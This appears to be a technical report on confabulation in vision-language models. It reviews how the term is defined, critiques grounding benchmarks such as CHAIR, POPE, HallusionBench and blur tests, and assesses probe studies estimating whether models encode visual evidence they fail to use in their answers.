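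Even a clear monitoring failure would explain only why the wrong answer was not caught, since something else must have produced "two". *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* describes clinical confabulation the same way, as monitoring that fails to detect a fault in the process that generated the memory. A single error can therefore involve both a filtering failure and a monitoring failure.

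### What AI researchers mean by "confabulation"

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, made an early case for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, summarise the main reason for preferring "confabulation", which is that it doesn't suggest a model has sensory experiences. This argument is weaker for VLMs, which process a kind of sensory input. De Boer and colleagues prefer "confabulation" for text models but think "hallucination" fits speech recognition systems better, because they convert a signal and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

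Researchers who use "confabulation" disagree about what it covers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for errors where the model lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot retrieve it. They repeated factual questions that a language model had answered wrongly, in up to 30 rewordings, with different instructions and sampling settings but no added hints. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*. If none did, they called it a confabulation, unless the model expressed uncertainty at some point, which put the error in a third category.

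The distinction has practical value because methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. However, the categories depend heavily on the prompts. Confabulations fell from 36% of the errors to 4% when the models were told they could say "I don't know", and most of the rest became expressions of uncertainty.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense from Kim and colleagues, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. It defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it can change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic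 illusion, because some runs recover the right answer. The earlier paper also excludes answers that are consistently wrong because of errors in the training data, which Kim and colleagues could count as confabulations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines the two ideas, describing answers that vary because the model lacks the knowledge.

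Other definitions depend on what the answer looks like:

- NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, includes any false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that diverges from its input.
- *ReFACT* (2025) applies the word to fluent, plausible text with subtle errors, such as "RNA" in place of "DNA".
- Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, applies it to content outside the range of plausible answers, such as an invented institution. Naming Sydney as Australia's capital belongs in a different category.
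- *Honest Lying* (2026), a study of AI agents that write notes to themselves after failed attempts, counts a note as confabulated if it leaves out the object that the task is about.

Whether the ostrich answer counts as confabulation depends on the definition. "Two" is a confabulation under NIST's definition but not under Marín's, since it is a plausible answer. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether some rewording of the question produces "three", and Zhou and colleagues found that "Count the legs of this animal" usually did not change a small Qwen model's answer. Papers also classify the Moses question differently. De Boer and colleagues list it as an example of confabulation, whereas Kim and colleagues use it to explain semantic illusions.

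From here on, *confabulation* keeps its broad clinical sense of a false or unfounded account given in good faith. For a model, "good faith" means only that it states the account as fact and shows no sign of doubt. Kim and colleagues' definition would often exclude the case this report is about, in which a model has the right information and still gives a false account. Under their definition, whether information counts as available would also depend on which prompts a researcher tried. For example, a probe might detect the ostrich's third leg even though no rewording of the prompt elicits "three". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that methods that act on internal states may reach knowledge that prompts cannot, and they leave the question open.

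The narrow definition also depends on a debatable reading of the clinical term. Kim and colleagues take "confabulation" to mean errors that arise from missing or inaccessible knowledge, which fits the gap-filling theory. But confabulating patients usually say they don't know when asked a question nobody could answer, and the woman who wanted to feed her baby did remember the baby. *Stranger than Fiction* notes that researchers outside the clinic define confabulation by the epistemic features of a claim, though they disagree about which ones.

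The word "unfounded" allows for answers that happen to be true. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* proposes that a confabulated memory does not depend in the right way on how the person represented the past event. The equivalent test for a VLM is to change the picture and see whether the answer changes. If a model answers "two" however many legs the pictured ostrich has, its answer is still unfounded when the ostrich has two. This broad definition groups together errors with different causes, so each error also needs a label for its cause, such as representation failure or utilisation failure.

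### Where the comparison is weak

Clinical theories explain mistakes about past events. HW could not go back to his wedding to check the date, but the model can still access the ostrich's visual tokens throughout its answer. A person who miscounts the legs in a picture in front of them has a problem with attention or perception, not memory. "Retrieval" is therefore a much looser term when applied to a VLM, where it means selecting from present input.

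This difference is less of a problem for reality filtering, because Schnider's patients also disregard what is around them. One patient at his clinic, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients of her own, although it should have been clear from the setting that she was not at work. But Schnider traces the filter to an ability to learn when expected events fail to happen. A VLM's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so it can at most adapt to what the conversation contains.

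Models also lack a healthy baseline. Clinical researchers can call a process faulty because they compare confabulators with healthy people and with other amnesic patients. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work, and the same process produces their correct answers. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* distinguishes an error in monitoring from a malfunction, because a check that works normally will still let some mistakes through. Without a norm for what a VLM's checks should catch, researchers have little basis for calling its errors malfunctions.

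The usual substitute is to compare a model with itself. Vo and colleagues showed that all five VLMs they tested identified the unedited subjects and answered the counting questions about them perfectly. This rules out a lack of knowledge about what an ostrich is, but it does not prove that the models can count legs. A model that answered from general knowledge, without using the legs in the image, would also score 100%, so the invented creature would make a better baseline.

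A probe result also isn't enough to show that a model believes something. HW's knowledge that he had four children led him to invent the adoption, but a "three" that a probe can decode from a model may have no effect on what the model does. Veikherman and colleagues add that they trained their probe on labels for correct answers, not on direct evidence of what the model had encoded.

*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects to both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because the terms imply perception, belief or agency that language models lack. De Boer and colleagues compare the models with human confabulation only in observable behaviour, since the models have no episodic memory or executive control. A probe that decodes "three legs" from the hidden states of a model that answers "two" does not show that the model believes there are three legs or experiences seeing them.

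## What grounding benchmarks can and cannot show

An answer is grounded when it depends on the image it is supposed to describe. Most grounding benchmarks use only a model's outputs. Researchers ask the model questions about images, then compare its answers with labels or with its answers about altered versions of the images. This requires no access to hidden states, so it works on commercial models as well as open ones. But a model can answer correctly without using the image, or incorrectly after encoding it correctly, so what a score means depends on what the test counts as an error.

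### Objects that are not in the picture

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. If two captions mention five objects between them and one of the five is not in its picture, CHAIRi is 20% and CHAIRs is 50%. Both measures cover only the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, a widely used set of photographs, so a caption with the wrong colour or count can still get a perfect score. The captioning models of 2018 named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions.

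CHAIR does not show why these errors occur, so Rohrbach and colleagues trained two models to look for causes. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. When a caption for an image of a plate of broccoli mentioned a fork that wasn't there, "fork" was a top prediction of the word model but not of the image model. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors of this kind, which suggests that a language prior contributed to them.

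CHAIR scores are also unstable, because they vary with the wording of the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked early VLMs for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second prompt produced longer texts, and the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Their replacement, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture. The other half are about absent objects, which the researchers chose at random, because they are common in the dataset, or because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

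An error in POPE is a "yes" to an absent object or a "no" to a present one. mPLUG-Owl, an early model, answered "yes" to 96% of the questions in the random version and got 53% right, so its score reflected a tendency to answer "yes" more than the content of the pictures.

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 POPE images. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. The errors included a scooter labeled as a motorcycle and unlabeled people in the background. The corrections moved InternVL2.5-26B from first place to tenth in the ranking by F1, POPE's main score.

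These error rates also limit what a POPE score can show. A model that answered every clear question correctly would score between about 85% and 95% on the original labels, depending on how it answered the ambiguous ones. All 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored between 87% and 91%. POPE is therefore no longer useful for ranking good models. RePOPE has better labels but is nearly as saturated, since many models already answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly in 2025. Researchers still use both. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no single measure has become standard and that papers still report CHAIR and POPE, while *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses the RePOPE labels for the MSCOCO part of its tests.

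Longer answers can contain many errors that a yes/no question would miss, but people disagree about what counts as an error. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset in which three annotators marked the characters of each answer that they considered hallucinated. Of the marked characters, 80–86% were marked by only one annotator. Annotators disagreed, for example, when a model correctly guessed where a photograph was taken. Some marked the guess as a hallucination because nothing in the picture explicitly identified the place. Whether such a guess is unfounded depends on how much evidence of the location the scenery provides.

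### Pairs of images with different answers

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models by asking the same question about different images. It has 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand to change the right answer. Some questions also appear without an image. The three main scores are the share of individual answers that are right, the share of images for which the model gets every question right, and the share of questions it gets right for every image. A model that repeats one answer whatever the image shows can do reasonably well on the first score but badly on the third. GPT-4V, the best model in the original tests, got 67.6% on the first score but only 31.4% on the third. Random guessing got 46.0% and 15.6%.

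The benchmark also assigns causes to errors. In one example, GPT-4V correctly answered without a map that Delaware was the farthest north of several states. It gave the same answer for a map on which the researchers had swapped Delaware and Arizona. Guan and colleagues call this *language hallucination*, meaning that stored knowledge overrode the image. If GPT-4V had given a different wrong answer for the edited map, they would have called the error a *visual illusion*.

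The edited map resembles the second run of Schnider's picture task, because an answer that was right before is now wrong. But as with the three-legged ostrich, the wrong answer does not show what caused the error. GPT-4V may have ignored the swapped names or failed to read the map's small print, and both count as language hallucination.

Scores on this benchmark have risen but still have room to improve. LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench* ranks Qwen3.5-27B first among 16 models at 70.0%, followed by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 69.8%. Wizwand's *Multimodal Hallucination Assessment on HallusionBench* listed GPT-5 mini at 63.2% in April 2026, and its *Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation on HallBench* listed GPT-5-Thinking as the top scorer at 65.2% in September 2025. These sites give one figure per model, although the benchmark has three main scores, so 70% is not directly comparable with GPT-4V's 31.4%. They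 also have little information on the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The questions have been public since 2023, so some of the improvement may come from models having trained on them.

### Blurring the whole image in steps

If a model gives the same answer after nearly everything in the picture is removed, that answer may never have depended on the details. Zhou and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmarks, including RePOPE, HallusionBench, MMStar and the altered animals of Vo and colleagues. They used three open models from 2024 and 2025: the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL (Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B) and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

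Each image appeared in its original form and at seven levels of Gaussian blur, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The blur windows were 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 31 and 61 pixels on a side, and at the largest even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. The models always produced their most likely words, so random sampling could not change an answer.

An answer counts as unchanged at a given blur level only if it has matched the original answer at every level so far. In one multiple-choice question about drinks, the answers ran A, A, A, C, C, A, C, A. Comparing only the first and last answers would suggest that blur made no difference, but under this rule the answer counts as changed from the fourth level onward.

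The rule matters most for yes/no questions. A model that guesses at random on a blurred image has a 1/2 chance of repeating its original answer. If its guesses are independent, the chance of repeating that answer at all seven levels of blur is (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. The results below are averages over the twelve benchmarks.

| | Qwen-3B | Qwen-7B | LLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer at the strongest blur | 49.2% | 45.2% | 57.6% |
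| Same answer at every level | 32.2% | 28.7% | 48.1% |
| Change in overall accuracy (percentage points) | −22.8 | −28.4 | −12.4 |
| Accuracy of unchanged answers, compared with overall accuracy on clear images (percentage points) | +0.3 | +3.1 | +0.9 |

Between 29% and 48% of answers did not change at any level of blur, and these answers were about as accurate as the models had been on clear images. LLaVA lost the least accuracy, but it also had the lowest accuracy on clear images. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can be stable because it makes little use of the detail that blur removes, so LLaVA's small loss may not show robustness.

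On RePOPE, about half of the answers stayed the same at every blur level, and 93.3% of those were correct, while accuracy over all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. These results could come from a model that says "no" whenever it cannot make out the object, so they do not by themselves show that models get credit for answers that ignore the picture. "No" is the correct answer to 56.8% of RePOPE questions, averaged over its three versions, so such a model would score exactly 56.8% at the strongest blur. Its unchanged answers would mostly be the "no" answers it had given to clear pictures, which would make up roughly half of all answers and would nearly all be correct.

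Such a model could have searched the clear picture carefully for a spoon, found none, and then found none in the blurred one. The 1-in-128 calculation does not rule this out, because a model with a fixed default answer is not guessing independently at each level. Splitting the surviving answers into "yes" and "no" would help, because continuing to answer "yes, there is a spoon" when no outline is visible is much harder to justify.

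Other results are harder to explain by a default "no". Asked in an MMStar question what some cows were eating, Qwen-7B answered "hay" at every blur level, though the correct answer was grain. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from a description of the picture to the general association between cows and hay. In another case, it had to calculate the difference between numbers in an image. The numbers it reported changed with the blur, but it kept fitting them to the same final answer, which happened to be correct. This is close to a veridical confabulation, because the numbers it gave as support for a true answer did not come reliably from the picture.

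Zhou and colleagues also covered 25%, 50% and then 75% of each image with grey squares. Between 48% and 65% of answers stayed the same throughout, depending on the model. But the last quarter of the image was still sharp, and it would have been enough to answer some questions.

### Blurring only the relevant region

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used a more targeted test. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", software extracts the word "spoon", an object detector draws a box around the best match, and another program traces its outline. Zhang blurs only that region and compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after. If P(w) is the probability of word w with the clear image and Q(w) its probability with the blurred one, the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is

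VSI = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum is zero if the probabilities don't change and grows as they move apart. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks (POPE, HallusionBench and MMVP, which tests simple visual features), the share of insensitive samples ranged from 40% to 97%. It was usually lowest on POPE and highest on HallusionBench.

A sample can count as insensitive even when the model's answer changes, so these figures are not the share of answers that stayed the same. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, the VSI is about 0.04 and the sample counts as insensitive. If it falls from 55% to 45%, the VSI is only 0.02, even though the answer has flipped to "no". The figures also include questions to which a model gave no usable answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, got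 stuck repeating a meaningless token on 333 of the 500 POPE questions.

On 200 samples, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur in 41.5% of cases when Zhang blurred only the region, but in 6.0% when Zhang blurred the whole image. The models therefore do respond to images, but are often insensitive to changes in particular regions. The 6.0% does not contradict the larger shares in Zhou and colleagues' test, because probabilities can change considerably without changing the top answer.

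The choice of which region to blur is a problem on POPE because half of its questions are about objects that are not in the picture. The detector still found a box in more than 97% of cases. If Zhang's sample kept POPE's even split, the detector must have boxed something else for nearly all of the absent objects. If it boxed a fork when the question was about an absent spoon, blurring the fork should not change a correct "no". This could account for much of the 42% of POPE samples that Zhang classes as insensitive.

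Zhang argues that the vision encoder registers the relevant evidence but the language model fails to use it. The support comes from 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. Linear probes on each model's vision encoder distinguished the blurred version of an image from the clear one with 72–79% accuracy, while the model's top answer changed on only 2–11% of the same images. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of at least 66 percentage points for every model.

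That subtraction overstates the case. A useless probe would be right half the time, so a model whose answers never changed would show a gap of 0.50 even if its encoder had registered nothing. More importantly, the probe detects blur, not the fact in question. An encoder may register that a patch has lost its sharp edges without having encoded that the patch shows a spoon. The result shows that the change reached the encoder's output, but not that the evidence for the right answer did.

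Insensitive answers were also mostly correct in some tests. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% in the fifth of samples with the lowest VSI and 0% in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, the error rate was 15% in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. When VSI alone was used to detect errors, its AUROC was typically between 0.45 and 0.60 on the three benchmarks. It reached 0.85 for mathematics questions and 0.87 for science questions with the largest model, but those results came from blurring the whole image and from only 34 and 46 questions.

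Zhang's most striking cases come from only 11 questions, on which three models were all confidently wrong and all had low VSI. In the six that Zhang shows, each model gave its wrong answer a probability above 99%. The models denied objects in plain view, for instance, or misjudged the colours of shapes, and blurring the region made almost no difference.

### Why an unchanged answer has several explanations

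A model may correctly answer "red" for the earlier photograph of the red traffic light both before and after a researcher blurs the lamp. The glow may still be visible at the top of the housing, or the model may infer the colour from the row of stopped cars. In either case the model has used the image sensibly. In Zhang's study, different models also tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to similar pretraining, but pictures with many other clues would produce the same agreement.

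Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence survives, but they call the share of answers unchanged at every level a conservative lower bound on detectable visual insensitivity. Requiring an answer to stay the same at every level is a strict test of stability. But some of the stable answers may be justified, so the share is not a lower bound on ignored evidence.

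Editing an image so that the right answer changes avoids this problem. If the light is now clearly green and the model still answers "red", no remaining clue justifies that answer. The swapped map in HallusionBench and the extra legs on Vo and colleagues' animals are edits of this kind, so they test grounding better than blur does. If the model's answer changes, something in the edited part of the image affected the output.

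Even a perfect set of edited images could not distinguish a representation failure from a utilisation failure. Two models could answer "green" to every question about a traffic light, one because its encoder discards colour and the other because its later layers do not use the colour information that its encoder preserves perfectly. Both would give the same answers with the same probabilities for every photograph, blur, mask and edit, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

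## Evidence that models encode what they answer wrongly

To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers have to examine the vectors behind the answer. The simplest way is to bypass the language model and work out the answer from the vision encoder's output. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this for six tasks that need no outside knowledge and compared the results with those of full VLMs built on the same encoders.

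### Vision encoders against the VLMs built on them

Fu and colleagues used four vision encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Each VLM used a connector to join one encoder to Vicuna, a 2023 language model. Training the VLM changed only the connector, so each encoder was the same inside the VLM as outside it.

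Three of the tasks involve matching points. For example, the first image has a mark on a cat's left ear, and the second shows another cat with four points labelled A to D, one of them on its left ear. The VLM gets both images and a multiple-choice question. To get the encoder's answer, the researchers compare its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and pick the most similar. They use similar comparisons for the art style and odd-object-out tasks. Only the depth task, which asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, needed a trained decoder.

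The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four encoders.

| Task | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM with a blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part on two different objects | 43 | 28 | 31 | 25 |
| Same point in two photographs of one scene | 68 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
| Parts with the same function | 33 | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| Which object is closer | 86 | 64 | 61 | 50 |
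| Same art style | 73 | 51 | 44 | 50 |
| Odd object out | 54 | 32 | 31 | 33 |

The encoder readout beat the VLM on every task. The gap was widest on the task that used two photographs of one scene, where DINOv2 alone scored 82% and the VLM built on it scored 17%. On most tasks, the VLMs scored about the same when given a blank image instead, and they chose the answer letters in similar proportions. Fu and colleagues found the same drop from encoder to VLM in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose encoders had been trained further with the rest of the model.

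Only part of this gap reflects visual evidence that the language model failed to use. On the task about function, the VLMs scored well below chance, which suggests that they had fixed preferences for certain answer letters or gave replies with no usable letter. The encoders reached only 33% on this task, and SigLIP was at chance, so the language model had little evidence to use. The scene-matching and depth tasks provide much stronger evidence that models encode what they answer wrongly.

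If the connector or the language model destroyed the visual information, the readout should stop working at some point after the encoder. Fu and colleagues applied it at every layer for four of the tasks, and it generally worked about as well as on the encoder's own output. The main exception was the last layer, where the DINOv2 version lost much of its signal on two tasks. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports similar results for newer models. Its linear probes did best in the late encoder or early language-model layers, although some cues, including colour, were only weakly decodable at any depth.

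The models might also have misunderstood the question. To test this, Fu and colleagues put one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and optimised them on 1,000 examples of each task. The first vector helped slightly and the others added little. If the models were failing to retrieve the information and a better prompt could fix that, the vectors should have helped more, because training could set them to any values, not just those of words.

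Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy the most. It also made the model attend more to the marked points and become less biased toward particular answer letters. On the scene-matching task, 49% of the original VLM's answers would have had to change for each letter to appear as often as it does in the answer key. That figure was 12% after fine-tuning the language model, 36% after fine-tuning the connector and 50% after fine-tuning the encoder.

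Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. A later result on depth supports this but suggests a more specific problem. *DepthLM* fine-tuned VLMs on text answers, without changing their architecture, and matched the accuracy of specialised depth models. It attributes the difficulty partly to differences between cameras and partly to "pixel reference", the model's trouble identifying which point in the image the question is about.

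### Readouts that receive the location

Fu and colleagues gave their readout the coordinates of the points, but the VLM has to find the marks itself. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of this difference in six newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. It compared a readout that received the points' locations with one that received only the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. The study also corrected the model's output for letter preferences, so that a habit of answering "A" would not be mistaken for hidden knowledge.

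In one task, the second image contained an exact copy of a squiggle marked in the first. Qwen3-VL-8B found the copy 41% of the time, while the readout with locations was right every time. That perfect score means little, because identical pixels produce nearly identical vectors before the language model processes them. The probe at the answer position is a fairer comparison. It was right 64% of the time, and a gap of 21 percentage points remained after correcting for letter preferences.

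With photographs of the same part on two different objects, the answer-position gap disappeared. Qwen3-VL-8B got 44% right, or 46% after the correction, and the probe got 43%. The readout with locations beat that probe by 16 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, 26 in InternVL3.5 and 14 in Gemma 3. So the visual tokens contained information about the match that never reached the position where the model chose its answer, as the failed-search account predicts. The failure came later with the squiggles, where the result of the comparison reached the answer position but did not determine the output.

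Zhang also tested whether the model used the signal that the probe had found at the answer position. Removing that signal at one layer, or making it two or four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Pushing the layer's state toward a different letter did have some effect, changing up to 4% of the squiggle answers. The edits also had almost no effect on answers about photographs of one scene, where Qwen3-VL-8B was right 77% of the time. So a probe can detect the right answer in a state, and the model can give that answer, without the model using the signal the probe detects. Copies of the signal in other layers might have compensated for the edit, but a high probe score can't show whether the model uses the signal.

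The study also weakens the inference that a component was at fault because fine-tuning it helps. Zhang trained only 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B's attention heads, selected because they compare the two images, and accuracy at matching parts rose from 43% to 71%. Training 32 random heads in the same layers raised it to 68%. Training a component can therefore improve accuracy a great deal even if the original fault was elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' result shows that the language model can learn to use the encoder's information, but it is weaker evidence about why the model did not do so before.

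### Estimating the share of utilisation failures

These studies compare average scores, which cannot show how many individual errors had the right evidence behind them. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that share directly. For an image and question X, let φ = 1 if the model's representations contain enough signal to support the right answer, and φ = 0 if they do not. The utilisation failure rate is

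μ = P(φ = 1 | the model's answer is wrong)

and the representation failure rate is 1 − μ. Nobody can observe φ, so a probe M takes its place, with M = 1 if it detects evidence for the right answer. The simplest estimate of μ is the share of wrong answers for which M = 1.

Veikherman and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colour, material or shape of a named object. Each question lists every permitted answer (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes). The questions cover 6,074 photographs from *Visual Attributes in the Wild*, a dataset in which people outlined objects or drew boxes around them and labelled their properties. The photographs show more than 17 objects on average.

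Their probe, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), uses the logit lens. For a red traffic light it works as follows:

1. Take the visual tokens inside the box around the light. At every layer, rank the whole vocabulary for each token, from most to least supported.
2. Find the best-ranked variant of "red", with or without a capital letter and a leading space. The token's score is the share of competing colour words that rank below it. Ten other colours in four variants make 40 competitors, so if "red" outranks 36 of them, the score is 0.9.
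3. Average the scores of all tokens in the box, which gives one number per layer.
4. Feed these numbers into a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the object is red. If the probability passes a threshold, the probe reports evidence for red.

The regression learns from the dataset's labels for what is present or absent, not from the VLM's answers. Both models process the image before the question, so the list of colours in the question cannot have put "red" into the visual tokens.

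M also requires evidence of the object itself. VELens can test for this by comparing the rank of the object's name inside and outside the box, but a probe that measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the box did better. Using VELens for attributes and the attention probe for objects gave a combined AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, compared with 0.94 and 0.90 using VELens for both.

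VELens also slightly outperformed an ordinary linear probe on colour, with AUROCs of 0.97 versus 0.93 in LLaVA and 0.94 versus 0.92 in Qwen. No single layer was best for every attribute. In Qwen, evidence of material was strong in early layers, while evidence of colour rose sharply near the final layer.

The probe detected both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. By this estimate, utilisation failures account for most of both models' errors.

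### Bounds for an imperfect probe

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 still makes mistakes, and probably more of them on the pictures that the VLM got wrong, which are likely to be harder than average. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derive bounds on μ from two altered copies of each image. In X₋, noise partly obscures the object but leaves it recognisable. In X₊, the object stays sharp and everything around it is blurred. Neither change alters the right answer. With every probability taken over the model's original errors, the theorem states that

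1 − P(M(X) = 0) / P(M(X₋) = 0) ≤ μ ≤ P(M(X) = 1) / P(M(X₊) = 1)

The lower bound matters most. For every 1,000 LLaVA errors, the probe detects evidence in 844 and none in the other 156. Some of the 844 may be false alarms, meaning representation failures that the probe missed. To limit the number of false alarms, the theorem assumes that when evidence is missing, the probe detects none at least as often as it does on the noisy images.

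Veikherman and colleagues report a lower bound of 77.5% on the share of LLaVA's errors that are utilisation failures. Since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775, the probe must have detected no evidence in about 69% of the noisy images. Under the assumption, at least 69% of the true representation failures are among the 156 errors without detected evidence. There can therefore be at most 156/0.693 ≈ 225 representation failures, which leaves at least 775 of the 1,000 errors as utilisation failures.

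For Qwen, the probe found no evidence in 300 of 1,000 errors. The reported lower bound is 61.0%, which implies a rate of about 77% on the noisy images and at most 390 representation failures. If the bounds hold, gap-filling, in which the model lacks the evidence and answers anyway, can explain at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors on these questions and 39% of Qwen's.

The upper bound is much less useful. Blurring the surroundings raised LLaVA's detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which puts the bound at about 97% (86.5/88.8). Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that tightening it would require a stronger way to emphasise the object.

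The lower bound depends heavily on the 69% rate. If the probe found no evidence in only 40% of true representation failures, the bound for LLaVA would fall to 61%, and at 20% it would fall to 22%. Nobody can measure the real rate, because that would require knowing φ.

The assumption is reasonable, but it may fail because noise removes misleading cues as well as evidence. The noisy object is still recognisable, so some evidence survives, and the probe should report no evidence more often when there is none. Suppose, however, that a model encodes a small banana at the back of a kitchen but not its colour. The probe may still report evidence for "yellow", because the model associates bananas with yellow. Noise over the banana makes it harder to recognise and so weakens this false cue. The probe would then report no evidence more often on the noisy image than on the original, the reverse of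 what the theorem assumes.

### What the probe may detect instead

The banana example is realistic. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) ran greyscale images through VLMs and trained linear probes to recover each object's usual colour. In some models, the probes succeeded on the averaged visual tokens inside the language model. A probe can therefore detect "yellow" from what a model associates with an object, even when the image contains no colour. Repeating the VELens analysis on objects with unusual colours would show how much this affects its results.

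Another problem is that a flexible probe may learn the task itself and use the hidden states only to tell examples apart. Training on random labels guards against this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every input of one type the same random label, such as "blue" for all bananas, so that a probe could score well only by memorising the labels. They call the gap between the probe's accuracy on real and random labels its selectivity.

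Low selectivity suggests that the probe may be learning the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model's representations, but selectivity also depends on those representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model. High selectivity would not rule out the banana cue, because the link between bananas and yellow is a real regularity in the data that a probe can exploit without memorising anything.

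VELens is less likely than most probes to have simply memorised its training labels. Its regression has one input per layer, whereas an ordinary linear probe has thousands. It still outperformed the alternatives on colours, materials and shapes that Veikherman and colleagues left out of its training, where a probe that had only memorised labels should have failed.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found a probe that relied on a shortcut. They trained probes on diagrams of lettered shapes joined by arrows. On some image patches, a probe for the colour of shape A scored almost perfectly by outputting whatever colour was in the patch, regardless of whether it belonged to A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without a shape A, for which the correct output was "none". The object half of M gives VELens a similar safeguard.

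Yoshida and colleagues could still decode the direction of arrows with the corrected probes, although Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 53.9% of questions about it correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they counted any accuracy above chance as success and used the best position at each layer. This standard is easy to meet, because the best of many positions can beat chance by luck.

They then replaced the hidden states at the informative positions with an average state, to test whether the model needed them. At the language model's input, this lowered accuracy on shapes by 52 points more than replacing random positions did. For arrow direction, the difference was half a point, but the model was already guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The test is therefore informative mainly about answers the model gets right.

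VELens also has an easier task than the VLM, because the box shows it where the traffic light is, while the VLM has to find the light among all the other objects. The closed list VELens chooses from is not an advantage, since the VLM sees the same list in its question. The box does not invalidate Veikherman and colleagues' estimate, because they count failing to find evidence that is present as a utilisation failure. But the estimate does not mean that LLaVA had the right colour available at the answer position in 84.4% of its errors. In Zhang's photographs, much of the evidence in the visual tokens never reached that position.

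A more serious problem is that the probe tests only the right answer. In the worked example, "red" outranked 36 of 40 competitors, but the four above it could all be variants of "green", the answer the model gave. "Red" would still score 0.9, which might be taken as evidence for red even though the representation supports green more strongly. Such an ambiguous encoding is a poor example of a model that encodes one colour and reports another. Running the same probe on each wrong answer would show how often the wrong answer scores higher.

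Some of the answers counted as errors may not be errors. To keep the list of answers short, Veikherman and colleagues merged similar labels, so "beige" counts as white, "silver" as gray, and "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" as triangular. A model that describes an octagonal sign as round is marked wrong, but none of the five permitted shapes fits an octagon well. Such cases could raise or lower the estimate, depending on how often the probe detects the merged label.

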